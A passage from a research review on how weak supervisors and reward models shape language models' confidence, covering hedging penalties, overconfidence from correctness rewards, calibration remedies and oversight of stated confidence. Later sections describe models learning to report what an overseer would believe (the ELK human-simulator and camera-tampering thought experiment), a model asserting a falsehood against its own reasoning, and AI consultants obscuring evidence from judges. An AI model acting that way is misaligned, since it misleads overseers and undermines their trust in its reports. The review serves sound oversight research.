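Raters are weak supervisors when they can't tell whether an answer is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects raters' judgment. They prompted language models to write in an assertive or a cautious way, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

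These are predictable errors, as this report uses the term. They depend partly on wording, which the student controls, so a student can learn to get a better rating for a wrong answer by sounding sure of it.

Raters can also penalize admitting ignorance more than making a mistake. When other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers, a refusal to answer lowered the rating far more than a factual error did. Quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), although this could be partly because better answers sound more assertive.

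Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary signs that models learn from this bias. Llama 2 13B Chat, which its developers trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But this is one model, and it differed from the others in many ways besides its preference training.

### A small bias against doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted hedges ("I think it's") and emphatic phrases ("I'm certain it's") in four preference datasets. They also tested a reward model that developers at OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on those datasets.

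| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Mean reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |

The raters were biased against expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. But plain wording can convey confidence, since people in the same study relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones.

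Hedging had a small effect on raters' choices. If the datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, raters chose 47% of the hedged ones. They preferred plain texts to hedged ones at most about 55% of the time. The reward model's bias looks much larger. By the loss formula above, the 5.89-point difference between its scores for plain and hedged wording corresponds to choosing the plain version 99.7% of the time.

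This comparison doesn't prove that the reward model amplified the raters' bias. The raters judged whole texts, whereas the reward model scored openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. Its training data may have included few such fragments, so these scores may be a poor guide to how it treats a hedge in a full answer. The hedged texts in the datasets may also have been worse in other ways, which would partly explain the raters' preference.

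To test for amplification, researchers could show raters pairs of complete answers that differ only in a hedge, train a reward model on their choices, and test it on similar new pairs. If the reward model preferred unhedged answers more strongly than the raters did, it would have amplified their bias. To find out whether overconfidence also grew, researchers would need to train one language model with that reward model and another with an unbiased one, then compare the language models' overconfidence gaps. They would also need to ask the raters how likely each answer was to be right, because a dislike of hedging is not a measure of the raters' own overconfidence.

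Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while models with RLHF did the reverse. Many of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty, so this fits the reward scores, which are higher for emphatic phrases than for hedges. But the Llama 2 comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters, because the models with RLHF had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and the base models had not.

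### A higher number on the same answer

Reward models can also be biased towards high confidence scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether raters had chosen or rejected that answer. The reward models also picked the rejected answer much more often when it had a high score and the chosen answer had a low one than when neither had a score.

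Raters probably didn't teach this preference directly, because preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The reward models may have generalised a preference for confident wording to high scores. They may also have treated a high score as evidence that the answer was right, which would be reasonable if the scores came from a calibrated model but not when they are random.

Leng and colleagues also tested how the bias affects students. On CommonsenseQA, models stated a range of confidence scores before training on preferences and mostly high scores afterwards. The researchers then trained two students on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One was trained with an ordinary reward model and the other with a version retrained to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The student trained with the ordinary reward model was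 worse calibrated.

This is the best evidence that a reward model's bias reaches the student, although retraining the reward model both removed the bias and made it reward appropriate doubt. The Llama students and their reward model came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a weaker model was not supervising a stronger one.

### Do newer reward models still penalise hedging?

Newer reward models penalise hedging heavily. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one, on four sets of questions. It measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, then measured again with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer. In the table, the plain-answer column is the sum of the other two.

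| Reward model | Right answer wins when plain | Right answer wins when hedged | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |

The older model was no better than chance even with plain answers, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its small penalty therefore doesn't mean that it was fairer to hedged answers. Two of the newer models rated a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time.

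A good reward model would score a wrong answer higher when the answer is hedged. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B did this only 2.4% of the time. AllenAI's model was an exception on one of the other sets, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong.

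Part of the penalty for hedging may be a side effect of fixing another bias. Older reward models favoured long answers, and developers trained several newer ones not to. Fein and colleagues found that some of these newer models penalise wordy answers even when they are right. Hedging makes an answer longer, so it could lose points for length too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto others.

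Language models that act as raters have a similar bias. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored confident and hedged versions of answers to job-interview questions. All seven scored the confident versions higher, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest difference, with averages of 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones. Replacing human raters with models therefore may not remove the bias.

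Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the reward models they tested, so their results don't show how much of the penalty a student would learn. They could remove most of the penalty by deleting one direction from the reward model's internal features. This would provide the unbiased reward model needed to test for amplification.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that calibration gets worse after pretraining comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to the four options closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much worse. Accuracy on other multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after RLHF, which suggests the model's confidence changed more than its knowledge.

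OpenAI measured answer probabilities, not stated confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, so a model can lose calibration in one without losing it in the other. OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the lost calibration came from human raters.

Later open models also state higher confidence after post-training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report an average stated confidence of 88% for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The base versions averaged 59% to 67% for Qwen and 19% to 52% for Llama, depending on the test. These figures don't include accuracy, so they don't show that the models' confidence became less justified.

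Post-trained models also differ widely in calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) tested five open models on seven tasks and found that the models' average ECE ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. On CommonsenseQA, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.025, while Gemma 3 4B had 0.295. Post-training evidently doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated.

### Overconfidence without a biased rater

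Developers often train reasoning models with a reward for correctness alone. Software checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so no rater's preferences affect the score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.3 whether it states a confidence of 30% or 99%. If it declines to answer, it gets nothing, so even a wild guess has a higher expected reward. Most benchmarks have the same flaw because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, a point that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit to Kalai and colleagues (2025).

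The reward also pushes up the probability that a model gives to its answer. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and "true" is the right answer to 70% of them. If it answers "true" with probability s, its expected reward is

0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

This is highest at s = 1. The model ends up certain of "true" but is right 70% of the time, an overconfidence gap of 30 points. Cross-entropy training on the correct answers would have taught it to give "true" a probability of 0.7.

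*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the best strategy under this reward always puts all the probability on a single correct response. That goes too far, because if a question has several correct responses, any mixture of them earns the full reward. Full confidence is also justified if a model always answers correctly, but it becomes a problem when the model is just as certain on questions it can't reliably answer, including new ones that resemble its training questions.

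In one experiment, after Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with a correctness reward, its mean confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as expected calibration error (ECE) using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Damani and colleagues found that the effect on calibration depended on whether accuracy improved. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

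| Test | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

After training, the ECE in both rows equals the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence every time. ECE still fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right, but it rose on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed. An AUROC of 0.50 means the stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes. The training prompts hadn't asked for a confidence score, so the rise in stated confidence was a side effect of training on answers. Adding a scoring rule to the reward can give the model an incentive to state its confidence accurately.

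Xie and colleagues compared training methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy, reduced the average expected calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both made its confidence less reliable. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Xie and colleagues explain that it rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers, not for giving either an accurate probability. Since the data were the same, the training method must account for much of the difference.

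The same calculation applies when a weak supervisor, rather than a reliable checker, marks the answers. Suppose the supervisor wrongly accepts "false" on 70% of a group of questions that the student can't tell apart. The student earns the most reward by always answering "false", so it becomes certain of the answer the supervisor wrongly accepted, even if the supervisor doubted every mark it gave.

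## How can a supervisor's miscalibration be kept out of the student?

Developers can recalibrate the supervisor, drop the labels that are probably wrong, or reward the student for stating accurate confidence. All three have worked in experiments, but each needs true labels, an automatic checker or an assumption about the supervisor's errors. The best calibration results come from students whose answers software could check, not from students of weaker models.

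### Recalibrating the supervisor

Temperature scaling is the remedy that takes the least effort, and Shum and colleagues found that it usually improves the student's calibration as well as the supervisor's. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the supervisor's confidence match its accuracy on a held-out validation set.

The method relies on the validation labels being right. Suppose a supervisor answers two-option questions with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so it needs no correction. Someone has labelled the validation set and got 20% of the labels wrong at random. The supervisor agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

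0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Ordinary temperature scaling treats this 0.74 as the supervisor's accuracy. It sets T to about 2.1, which lowers every confidence of 0.9 to 0.74 and makes a calibrated supervisor underconfident by 16 percentage points.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* corrects for the wrong labels by working backwards. Let k be the number of options and ε the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the other options. A true accuracy of A then appears as

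Ã = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) ÷ (k − 1)

Solving this for A in the example gives (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9, the right target. The software makes this correction in each confidence bin and then chooses T. The correction requires knowing how many labels are wrong but not which ones.

If labellers confuse some options more often than others, the developer needs a noise matrix instead of a single error rate. The matrix gives the probability of each label for each true answer. For each bin, the software counts how often each prediction occurs with each noisy label. Multiplying this table of counts by the inverse of the noise matrix estimates the table that true labels would have produced, and the share of counts on its diagonal estimates the accuracy.

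The table shows the ECE of classifiers on medical images when 20% of the validation labels were wrong. The classifiers had been trained on correct labels, and the software was given the error rate.

| Pictures | No scaling | Scaling on true labels | Ordinary scaling on noisy labels | Corrected scaling on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Skin lesions | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
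| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.025 |

On all three datasets, ordinary scaling on noisy labels did worse than no scaling. The corrected version did nearly as well on two of them as scaling on true labels.

Developers rarely know the error rate, so the thesis also tests a noise matrix estimated from noisy training labels. This worked less well. More than 60% of the chest X-rays show no disease, and the estimate was poor for such unbalanced classes. With 5% of the labels wrong, corrected scaling gave an ECE of 0.129, compared with 0.057 for ordinary scaling. The correction helped only when the noise reached 20%.

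The correction also assumes that, for a given true answer, mistakes in the labels are independent of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8, and the validation labels contain exactly the same mistakes. The supervisor then agrees with every label, so ordinary scaling raises its confidence towards 1. The correction formula gives an impossible accuracy of 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, which the algorithm caps at 1. Either way, a calibrated supervisor becomes overconfident by 20 percentage points. A developer could notice the problem from the impossible accuracy, but if fewer mistakes overlapped, the formula might still give a plausible one.

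### Choosing which weak labels to use

Two studies of weak-to-strong training tried to avoid training the student on bad labels. Lang and colleagues added a classifier to the student to estimate the probability that the student already knew the answer to a question. They trained the classifier on the student's answers to ARC, a set of school science questions, marked against the true labels. On a new task, the student trained on its own answer instead of the supervisor's label if the estimate was above 0.8. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

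With GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, this raised the student's accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 83.3%. On yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 68.6%, far below the ceiling of 89.9%.

*Trust Functions* describes a filter that predicts whether the supervisor's answer is right. The filter is a small network that takes the supervisor's hidden state at the end of the answer as input, much like the probes that Xi and colleagues used to relabel confidence. The researchers trained it on true labels from MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets, where the student learned only from the labels with the highest scores.

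The filter helped most when the supervisor was poor. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model with 43.1% accuracy supervised a 13-billion-parameter one. The student's accuracy was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the filtered ones. Training on the same number of true labels gave 81.2%. When a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model supervised a 14-billion-parameter one, random weak labels already gave 86.0%, and filtering raised this to 87.1%.

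Neither study measured the student's calibration. *Trust Functions* reports the ECE of the filter's scores (0.03 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.11 to 0.14 on mathematics) but evaluates the students only on accuracy.

Filtering could make a student more overconfident. On chess puzzles, the filter favoured easy ones, and 95% of the labels it kept were right. A student that sees mostly easy questions with correct labels gets few examples of when to be unsure. Cacioli's model became confident about almost everything for a similar reason. Lang and colleagues' method has a different risk, because training a student on its own answers can strengthen any confident mistakes that the classifier misses.

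A developer also has to decide how high a trust score must be. *Trust Functions* suggests checking a small sample of true labels from the new task. If n labels in the sample score above the threshold and a share r of them are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share of wrong labels is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 500 such labels, 4% of them wrong and δ = 0.05, the limit is 9.5%. When the researchers applied this rule with a maximum of 10%, it kept only 16% of the weak labels. The formula holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but they tried many thresholds and chose the passing one that kept the most labels, which weakens the guarantee.

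### Rewarding accurate confidence

The other remedies change the student's reward. As the last section showed, a reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. A proper scoring rule does. Suppose a student has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of c. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when c = p. Lower scores are better, so the student does best by stating its true probability.

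The Brier score can't be the whole reward, though. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, gets a perfect score of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.21 at best. Damani and colleagues therefore combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

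reward = z − (c − z)²

With c = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the student also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If the Brier score has twice the weight of correctness, a student that reports its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On hard questions, the student can get a higher reward, 0, by stating a confidence of 0 in an answer that is sure to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a proper scoring reward avoids this problem if a right answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one.

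They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
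| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The last two rewards don't meet the condition, and accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the trained models began to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that training will go well. One reward that meets it, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, lowered accuracy on the easier questions in a mathematics dataset from 53.1% to 33.1%. A reward can also meet the condition while penalising overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues found that models mostly erred in the direction that was penalised less.

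In Damani and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for the model trained with the correctness reward. The RLCR prompt also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward. Adding that analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised its ECE only to 0.09.

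### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict between the two. On the 2024 AIME, their Qwen3-8B model scored 40.0% after training for correctness and 32.8% after training with RLCR's combined reward. They also offer a proof that, for an overconfident model, the changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration.

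The proof assumes that more confident responses are more often right, so favouring less confident responses would lower accuracy as well as average confidence. But the proof's calibration step includes only the change in confidence. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by 1 point and mean confidence by 0.1 points, so the overconfidence gap shrinks. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in a shift of this kind mean confidence can never rise by more than accuracy does.

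The measured loss of accuracy is also smaller than the AIME result suggests. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 7.2 points is about two problems. Over Ma and colleagues' five mathematics tests, the RLCR model averaged 56.5% and the model trained for correctness averaged 57.4% when both had to state their confidence. Without that request, the model trained for correctness scored 60.4%, so most of the apparent loss came from asking for confidence in the prompt.

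Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than the correctness reward on HotpotQA and 0.2 points less accurate on mathematics. Tan and colleagues found a difference of 1.4 to 2.1 points on one mathematics dataset and less on the others. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B model that Ma and colleagues used. It scored 65.3% on mathematics with RLCR and 64.2% with a correctness reward.

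Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, rewards correct answers and accurate confidence numbers, and keeps the two signals separate during training. In their tests, it averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, better than RLCR on both. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR on mathematics (64.7%), which suggests that separating the rewards isn't essential.

DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule either, as Tan and colleagues point out. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the model's success rate on the question with whether this answer was right. If the two have equal weight and the model is right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones minimises its average penalty by always stating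 0.85, the more common target, so it learns to be overconfident by 15 percentage points. A squared penalty would be smallest at the average target, 0.70.

### Starting with a wider range of confidence

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) note in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that rewarding forecasts by their Brier score should produce calibrated forecasters but makes calibration worse in practice.

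One obstacle that Wang and colleagues identify is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, and it changes the probability of each level in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model states 95% in 600 of 1,000 answers and 30% in one, the push towards 30% is 600 times weaker for the same advantage in reward. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. When they trained one of them with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model had mostly moved between a few high numbers.

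Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and an automatic checker marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target confidence for each answer is the average of its mark and the model's success rate on that question. The training set contains the same number of answers for each target, so low targets are no longer rare. The model learns the confidence numbers from all the answers, but the reasoning only from the right ones.

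Running CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086, and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 and accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%. It also lowered ECE for the four other reward methods tested. The gains depend on both stages, since CalibSFT alone left an ECE of 0.142.

### What the remedies can't detect

RLCR, DCPO and CalibSFT all depend on a reliable checker. If a weak supervisor marks the answers instead, the student gets the best expected Brier score by stating its chance of being marked right. Suppose the supervisor reverses 20% of its marks at random. A student that is right 90% of the time learns to state 0.74, the same wrong target as in the temperature-scaling example. If the supervisor always approves a certain kind of wrong answer, the student learns to give answers of that kind with a confidence of 1.

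The filters have a similar weakness. They learn what a reliable answer looks like from questions with true labels, so they can miss a mistake that looks reliable, as Xi and colleagues' probe did with confident misconceptions.

None of these remedies can tell an unknown predictable error from the truth without outside information, because both produce the same training data. That information can come from a weaker model instead of true labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a strong model using a weaker one that is assumed to be calibrated. Suppose the weaker model always gives an event a probability of 50%, while the stronger one gives 10% half the time and 70% the other half, an average of 40%. Since the two can't both be calibrated, the stronger one must be miscalibrated. The method adjusts the stronger model's probabilities by the smallest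 amount that removes the contradiction. Using base models to correct their instruction-tuned versions in this way reduced ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks.

They also prove that improvement can be guaranteed only if the two models contradict each other. If both models are overconfident about the same questions, their probabilities may be consistent, and assuming the weaker one is calibrated would hide the error.

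### From checkable tasks to others

Developers could avoid weak supervision of confidence by training the model's confidence only on tasks with reliable answers and hoping that the calibration transfers to other tasks. The table gives the ECE of two models on the kind of task they trained on and on other tasks. The Qwen2.5 results are from Damani and colleagues, and the Qwen3 results are from Wang and colleagues.

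| Model and training task | Test | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
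| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Eight other datasets | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR reduced ECE by a third to a half compared with the untrained model, while the correctness reward increased it. But RLCR's ECE was still two to seven times as high on those tasks as on the tasks it had trained on. Starting with CalibSFT reduced RLCR's ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.31 to 0.18.

Confidence seems to adjust too little when questions get harder. The accuracy of Wang and colleagues' RLCR model fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. On unfamiliar datasets, Damani and colleagues' model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

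A warm-up that improves calibration can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR, its ECE on other tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

The label filters worked well only on tasks similar to those they were trained on. After training on ARC, Lang and colleagues' classifier predicted whether the student knew the answer with an AUROC of 0.89 on other science questions, but 0.48 on mathematics word problems, slightly worse than guessing. The trust filter transferred from one multiple-choice dataset to another but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Researchers could see these failures because they had true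 labels for the new tasks. On work that nobody can check, a filter or a confidence score could fail just as badly without anyone noticing.

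## Can an overseer trust the stated confidence of a model it cannot check?

An overseer can often use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, but shouldn't rely on it to accept answers that nobody can check. Today's best models are fairly well calibrated on some sets of questions and badly overconfident on very hard ones. Without true labels, an overseer may not be able to tell whether a model is well calibrated or overconfident on a given set.

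### Accepting, checking and refusing

An overseer, who may be a person or a weaker model, has to accept each answer, check it or refuse to use it. Suppose that checking an answer costs c and acting on a wrong one costs L. If the answer has a probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. That is cheaper than checking when

p > 1 − c ÷ L

If a mistake is 20 times as bad as having to do a check, the overseer should accept answers with a confidence above 0.95 and check the rest. But if answers with a stated confidence of 0.96 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one is on average four times as bad as checking it. When the overseer can't check an answer, it can only accept or refuse it, so inflated confidence leads directly to a bad decision.

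This rule depends on calibration. An overseer who can check a tenth of the answers, and wants to find as many mistakes as possible, needs only discrimination, because the ranking of the answers determines which ones to check. The stated confidence of an overconfident model can therefore help an overseer choose which answers to check, even when it would be dangerous to use it to decide which answers to accept.

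### Scoring confidence against a weak supervisor's labels

A calibration test can favour the wrong student if the only labels come from a weak supervisor. Suppose every question has two options and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. One student copies all the supervisor's predictable errors and states a confidence of 1.0. A second is always right but states 0.8, and a third is always right and states 1.0.

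| Student | ECE, supervisor's labels | ECE, true labels | Brier score, supervisor's labels | Brier score, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the errors, states 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always right, states 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Always right, states 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The perfect student is the only one that looks miscalibrated when measured against the supervisor's labels. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but with these labels it ranks the students in the exact reverse of their true order.

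An overseer who knows the supervisor's accuracy can do a little better. Let w be that accuracy and a the share of questions on which student and supervisor agree. With two options, the student's accuracy must lie between

a + w − 1 and 1 − |a − w|

The student that copies everything has a = 1, so both limits equal 0.8 and the overseer can see that it is overconfident by 20 points. The other two students have a = 0.8, which allows any accuracy from 0.6 to 1.0. A student that states 0.8 could therefore be overconfident by 20 points, underconfident by 20 points or anywhere in between. Its actual calibration depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with the supervisor, which the overseer can't determine from the supervisor's labels.

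### Reporting what the supervisor would believe

A student can also learn to answer as its supervisor would, even when the student has better information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a thought experiment about a vault that protects a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-looking result. Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal calculations.

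People can label only the situations they understand, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope it generalises. Two kinds of reporter would fit the labels equally well. A direct translator puts the model's understanding into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. They give different answers only when the footage would fool people, and the training set contains no such cases. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

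The same problem affects confidence. Christiano and colleagues assume that people reason with probabilities, so a human simulator can report both what a person would believe and how sure they would be. Suppose people who see a diamond on camera are 99% sure that it is there, and in situations they understand, they are right 99% of the time. The simulator also reports 99%, so it is calibrated in every test on those situations. It still reports 99% when a more sophisticated plan has replaced the diamond with a fake.

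An overseer who asks the same question repeatedly may still not learn how confident the model is. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters, which are trained to answer questions about what a model knows, for giving varied answers. The theory was that a human simulator, which answers as a person would, would be too predictable. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of randomness and samples from the answers a person would consider possible. How often it gave each answer would then match the person's confidence in that answer, so an overseer who measured confidence by answer frequency would learn only what people already believe.

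The thought experiment shows that a human simulator could pass the training test, but not that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they think direct translation may be the most natural solution for a model that already understands the situation. Burns and colleagues saw a much simpler version of the failure when they put the supervisor's opinion in the prompt and the student learned to repeat it.

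Current models sometimes state things they don't appear to believe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. For example, when instructed to, it wrote that the moon landing was faked after noting in its reasoning that this was false. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's answer is its best estimate. These answers aren't evidence of a human simulator, though, because the instructions explain them.

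### Weaker judges of stronger models

One approach to scalable oversight has stronger models argue before a weaker judge. In debate, two models defend opposite answers, while in consultancy a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of an AI model is structured like consultancy, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It also cites earlier experiments in which human judges of consultancies often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

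Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true or false statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between two statements before and after the arguments. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

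| Judge | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

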